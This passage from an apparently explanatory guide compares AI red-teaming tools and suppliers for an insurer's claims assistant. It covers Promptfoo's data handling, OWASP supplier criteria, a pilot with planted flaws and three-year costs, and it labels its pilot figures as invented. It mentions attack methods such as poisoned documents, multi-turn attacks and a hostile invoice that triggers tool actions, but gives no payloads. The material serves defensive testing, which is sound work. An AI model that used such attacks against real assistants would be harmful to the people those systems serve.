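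There is also a good argument for buying both from one company. Anaconda points out that customers who buy red teaming, guardrails and compliance evidence from separate suppliers have no policy shared across all three. CrowdStrike plans to turn Dreadnode's findings into recommended rules for its live defence. At the insurer, such a rule could block suspicious invoices while the developers repaired the permission check.

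However, the same connection can spoil later tests because CrowdStrike also plans to use Dreadnode's testing data to improve its defensive models. The insurer should therefore keep its held-back invoices out of both products.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates a different conflict of interest, because Promptfoo also tests applications built on rival models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how its own models compare, and Promptfoo's default grader is an OpenAI model. But OpenAI gains little by hiding a fault in a customer's application, and anyone can read Promptfoo's code and choose another grader. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep supporting a diverse range of models and providers.

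How much the tool's ownership matters depends on the test. If the insurer is looking for a leaked claim reference, ownership doesn't affect the result, because the test only checks whether the marker string is in the reply. If the insurer is using Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a competitor's, a judge model from a third company should score the saved replies, and a person should check a sample.

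OpenAI also offers enterprise customers a managed service, OpenAI Red Teaming. OpenAI tells customers not to use it to analyse open-source or other third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. The claims assistant almost certainly contains such code, so the insurer would need to settle the question of permission before signing.

### What Promptfoo's open licence covers

The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that OpenAI pledged to keep Promptfoo open source under its current licence. If OpenAI stopped developing Promptfoo, an open licence would let the insurer keep using and changing its existing copy, and let other companies develop their own versions from the code that is already public.

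The licence doesn't oblige OpenAI to fix bugs or to run the servers that the free tool relies on. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists the features that run only on those servers, including the insurance plugins, `bola`, and the two recommended strategies, Meta Agent and Hydra. Someone who took over the public code would have a good harness without many of its best attacks.

### What Promptfoo sends out

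Promptfoo always runs the target evaluation on the user's own machine. Other functions can send data to Promptfoo's servers:

| Activity | What the servers receive |
|---|---|
| Generating attacks without an OpenAI key or login | The application's purpose, the plugin settings and the user's email address |
| Grading without an OpenAI key or login | The prompt, the assistant's reply and the grading criteria |
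| Filling in the forms that set up or test a target | Whatever the user enters, including web addresses and login headers |
| Running `promptfoo redteam poison` | Complete documents and the attacker's goal, even if the user has a key |
| Ordinary use | Telemetry, such as which commands and types of plugin the user ran, sometimes with an email address |

Adding an OpenAI key redirects most generation and grading to the user's own account, but not the `poison` command in the fourth row. This exception is easy to miss, and a tester might give the command real policy papers to work from when preparing hostile documents to test a document search.

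Users can turn off remote generation with one setting:

```
export PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REMOTE_GENERATION=true
```

Promptfoo warns that this setting "is not a network isolation guarantee". It doesn't turn off telemetry, account and licence checks, sharing, cloud syncing or test requests from the setup forms, and it doesn't affect any outside provider the user has configured. Telemetry has its own switch, and Promptfoo says that using it sends a single message to record the choice.

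The test environment's network rules give a firmer guarantee, as long as they block the three addresses Promptfoo publishes, one each for generation and grading, consent to harmful plugins, and telemetry.

Blocking the servers also removes every attack that depends on them, so the next scan may find fewer problems only because it ran fewer attacks. The insurer should compare the plugins it requested with those that produced results. Promptfoo sells an on-premise edition that runs every plugin inside the customer's network.

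### OWASP's questions for suppliers

In February 2026, OWASP published the first version of its criteria for choosing a red-teaming supplier, which cover both consultants and automated tools. According to Help Net Security, the warning signs in the criteria include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, tests that check the model's output but not its tool calls, and scores with no explanation of how severity was calculated.

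The good signs are harder to check from a sales presentation. For each of them, the insurer could ask for something specific:

| What OWASP looks for | What the insurer could ask to see |
|---|---|
| Custom tests that find something new | A redacted finding that depended on one customer's own application |
| Tests of tool calls and stored memory | A trace in which the reply was harmless and the action wasn't |
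| People who verify serious findings | The share of critical flags that reviewers rejected last quarter |
| Reproducible attacks over several turns | The full log of one attack, and its success rate over repeated attempts |
| Clear rules for customer data | Every outside model provider that receives prompts, and how long each keeps them |

OWASP also wants logs that allow "deterministic replay" of an attack. A supplier can provide this from a saved record, but the insurer should be wary of any supplier that promises identical replies from a hosted model.

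OWASP's criteria distinguish simple systems from advanced ones. The claims assistant fits both groups, because customer chatbots with document retrieval count as simple and anything that calls tools counts as advanced. The German security firm usd reviewed the criteria and finds this division too broad, since a supposedly simple chatbot can still handle sensitive data or trigger actions.

usd also thinks the criteria give too much prominence to automated tools and look too narrowly at AI, when most assistants sit inside websites and databases that need testing as well. It sells that kind of broader test, so it has an interest in the argument. But OWASP AI Exchange likewise treats conventional security testing as one of three strategies for testing an AI system.

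OWASP receives sponsorship from companies that sell AI security products, including F5, NeuralTrust and Straiker, which were among the new sponsors it thanked in March (OWASP, 2026). ReversingLabs reports that the spring update of OWASP's product landscape drew on submitted solutions. The landscape is useful for finding suppliers, but a listing in it is therefore weak evidence that a product works.

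### A pilot with planted flaws

A sales demonstration usually runs on an application the supplier chose. The insurer can learn more by testing each candidate tool on a copy of the claims assistant with known flaws.

1. Someone who won't run the tests plants 12 flaws and proves with a scripted attack that each one works.
2. The same person prepares a second copy with none of those flaws.
3. Every candidate gets the same description of the assistant, the same fake accounts, and enough requests for three runs on the flawed copy and one on the repaired copy.
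4. A reviewer reads the flagged replies without knowing which tool flagged them.
5. The insurer exports the logs and tries to judge one run again with its own detector.
6. Everyone records their hours, including the supplier's engineers.

The flaws should vary in how hard they are to find. A missing check in the policy lookup is easy to find. Other flaws could appear only one time in 20, only on the third message of a conversation, or only in the email stub while the reply looks normal. Another might make the assistant reveal a claim reference spelled backwards.

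The results might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| | Open-source set | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found in at least one of three runs | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Flaws found in all three runs | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| False alarms in 1,500 replies from the repaired copy | 75 | 30 | 3 |
| Log export | Prompts, replies and tool calls | Prompts and replies | PDF summary |
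| Staff hours | 60 | 25 | 10 |

Platform B takes the least work and raises hardly any false alarms, partly because it misses half the flaws. Those two advantages could put it first if the insurer added up weighted scores. A minimum standard for log export prevents this. Platform B exports only a PDF summary, from which nobody can re-judge the results, so it fails the standard whatever its other scores.

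The difference between eight flaws and nine is too small to show which of the other two is better. If Platform A found two flaws that the open-source set missed, and the open-source set found one that Platform A missed, chance could easily explain the difference. But together they would have found ten of the 12 flaws, which is an argument for using both. The gap in repeatability, eight flaws against five, is more interesting and might justify three more runs.

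At thirty seconds each, reviewing 75 false alarms per run takes 156 hours over a year's 250 runs, and reviewing 30 takes about 63 hours. The reviewer has to check the trace before counting a flag on the repaired copy as false, because the assistant may have a real flaw that nobody planted. Finding one should count in the tool's favour.

A pilot like this tests the tools only on flaws that the insurer could think of. Having an experienced human tester explore the same copy freely for a few days would show whether all the tools miss the same kind of flaw.

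### Published prices, and how Promptfoo counts

Promptfoo limits free use to 10,000 probes a month and doesn't publish prices for its two paid editions. The insurer's 375,000 responses a year average 31,250 a month.

Those two numbers are comparable only if they count probes the same way. In garak, a probe is a packaged test, but Promptfoo's *Open Source Limits* uses the word for a single request to the target, so each of the five attempts at a prompt counts, as does each turn of a conversation. The insurer's usual testing is just over three times the free allowance. If every attempt were a five-turn conversation, the insurer would need 156,250 probes a month, nearly 16 times the allowance.

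Once a user exceeds the limit, Promptfoo blocks new red-team scans until the first of the next month. Six full runs use 9,000 probes and fit within the limit. Promptfoo's description suggests that a seventh could also finish, but the insurer needs about 21 runs a month.

The insurer may be able to stay within the limit by running its 300 fixed prompts as an ordinary evaluation, with its own detectors, and saving the 10,000 probes for attacks that Promptfoo generates. The limit applies to red-team scans, while the free edition includes all of Promptfoo's ordinary evaluation features without a stated limit. The insurer should ask Promptfoo to confirm that ordinary evaluations don't count toward the limit before planning a year of testing.

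Companies that store logs publish more of their prices. Langfuse's *Pricing* lists 50,000 free units a month and, on paid plans, a charge of $8 for each extra 100,000. If every trace, step and score counts as one unit, the invoice attack's five-step trace and its one verdict use seven. The insurer would then need about 219,000 units a month. The Core plan includes 100,000, and the excess would add less than $20 to its fee.

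But users on that plan can access their data for only 90 days. The trace store therefore can't also serve as the archive, and the harness should copy every run to the evidence store as soon as the run finishes.

According to *Important*, an undated notice from the gateway company Portkey, requests beyond 10,000 a month still go through on the free plan, but Portkey stops logging them. With two model calls per response, the insurer would reach the limit early in its fourth run, and the harness would receive no error. The notice gives a starting price of $49 for the Pro plan, which covers 100,000 logs a month. Before choosing any hosted log store, the insurer should find out what happens at the limit.

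Access control can cost more than storage. Confident AI, an evaluation platform, includes single sign-on and custom permissions in its $2,000-a-month Team plan but not in its $200-a-month Starter plan, a difference of $64,800 over three years. Grafana Labs, which sells general monitoring products, requires a minimum commitment of $25,000 a year for its enterprise plan.

### Three years of costs

The following comparison uses the insurer's usual 250 runs a year. The hours and the licence price are assumptions, so another organisation should replace them with its own. Staff cost $100 an hour, and each response and its verdict together cost one cent in model calls.

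Each run produces 80 flagged replies for someone to read, about as many as the earlier judge would flag after the developers had fixed most of the faults. Storage covers the text records and one copy of each invoice per run, at $1 per gigabyte per month, which is what Confident AI charges for extra data and is expensive for plain files.

| Cost over three years | Build everything | Combine open-source tools | Buy a platform |
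|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | $120,000 (1,200 hours) | $40,000 (400 hours) | $15,000 (150 hours) |
| Upkeep | $180,000 (600 hours a year) | $90,000 (300 hours a year) | $30,000 (100 hours a year) |
| Reading flagged replies | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Model calls | $11,250 | $11,250 | $11,250 |
| Licence | $0 | $0 | $180,000 |
| Storage | $8,500 | $8,500 | $8,500 |
| Leaving | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
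| Total | $379,750 | $209,750 | $314,750 |

Leaving a platform requires exporting the logs, writing new adapters, and running the old and new tools side by side until their success rates can be compared. Building or combining tools also creates transition work, because somebody has to take over when the maintainer gets another job.

Model calls and storage make up less than a tenth of the open-source total, and doubling them for everyone would not change the order. The licence price does change it. Compared with the open-source tools, the platform saves 850 hours of setting up and upkeep but costs $10,000 more to leave, so the two options cost the same when the yearly licence is:

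(850 × $100 − $10,000) / 3 = $25,000

Below that price the platform is cheaper. The assumed licence of $60,000 a year is well above it, but three other assumptions can move the break-even point:

- If the open-source tools need 600 hours of upkeep a year instead of 300, it rises to $55,000. An abandoned fuzzer or a few changed interfaces could account for much of that.
- If Platform A's lower number of false alarms in the pilot held up, it would save 94 hours a year and raise the break-even point to about $34,000.
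- If every attempt were a conversation like the earlier 19-call example, model calls would cost about $107,000 over three years. Attacker and scorer calls would make up about $79,000 of this. If the licence included them, the break-even point would rise to about $51,000.

Building everything looks impractical in this table, though coding agents could sharply reduce the 1,200 hours of setup. They would also speed up work on the open-source tools. The organisation would still have to maintain its harness and read flagged replies, and it would have no outside users to help find bugs.

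The comparison leaves out human testers, whom the insurer needs whichever option it chooses. It also leaves out the cost of a fault that one option finds and another misses. A single leak of customer data could easily cost more than the $105,000 difference between the platform and the open-source tools, so the insurer should run the pilot before negotiating the price.

### Advice for three kinds of organisation

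A small firm with one chatbot can do without a platform. If it runs the same 1,500 single-message attacks once a week, it averages 6,500 probes a month, which is within Promptfoo's free allowance. It can track faults where its developers already track them and hash its logs with the standard commands. Any money left over is probably best spent on a few days with an outside tester who examines the chatbot's permissions. Giving the chatbot fewer tools costs nothing and removes whole categories of attack.

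A regulated firm, such as the insurer, should keep its raw logs, evidence controls and private prompts in-house, whatever else it buys, because it may have to explain a test result long after the supplier has changed owners. Anaconda makes the fair point that evidence gathered in the week before an audit costs far more than evidence collected along the way. The insurer could start with open-source tools and add a platform if the pilot shows that it finds flaws the other tools miss. For an independent check before major releases, the insurer should hire testers who don't supply its filters.

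A model developer has good reasons to build most of its toolchain. It runs far more tests than an insurer, and it can train an attacker against its own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. If it competes with OpenAI, it also has reason to avoid Promptfoo's hosted grading, which could give OpenAI the replies of an unreleased model. But for an independent check, it needs outside testers with access to the full logs and a contract that lets them publish what they find.
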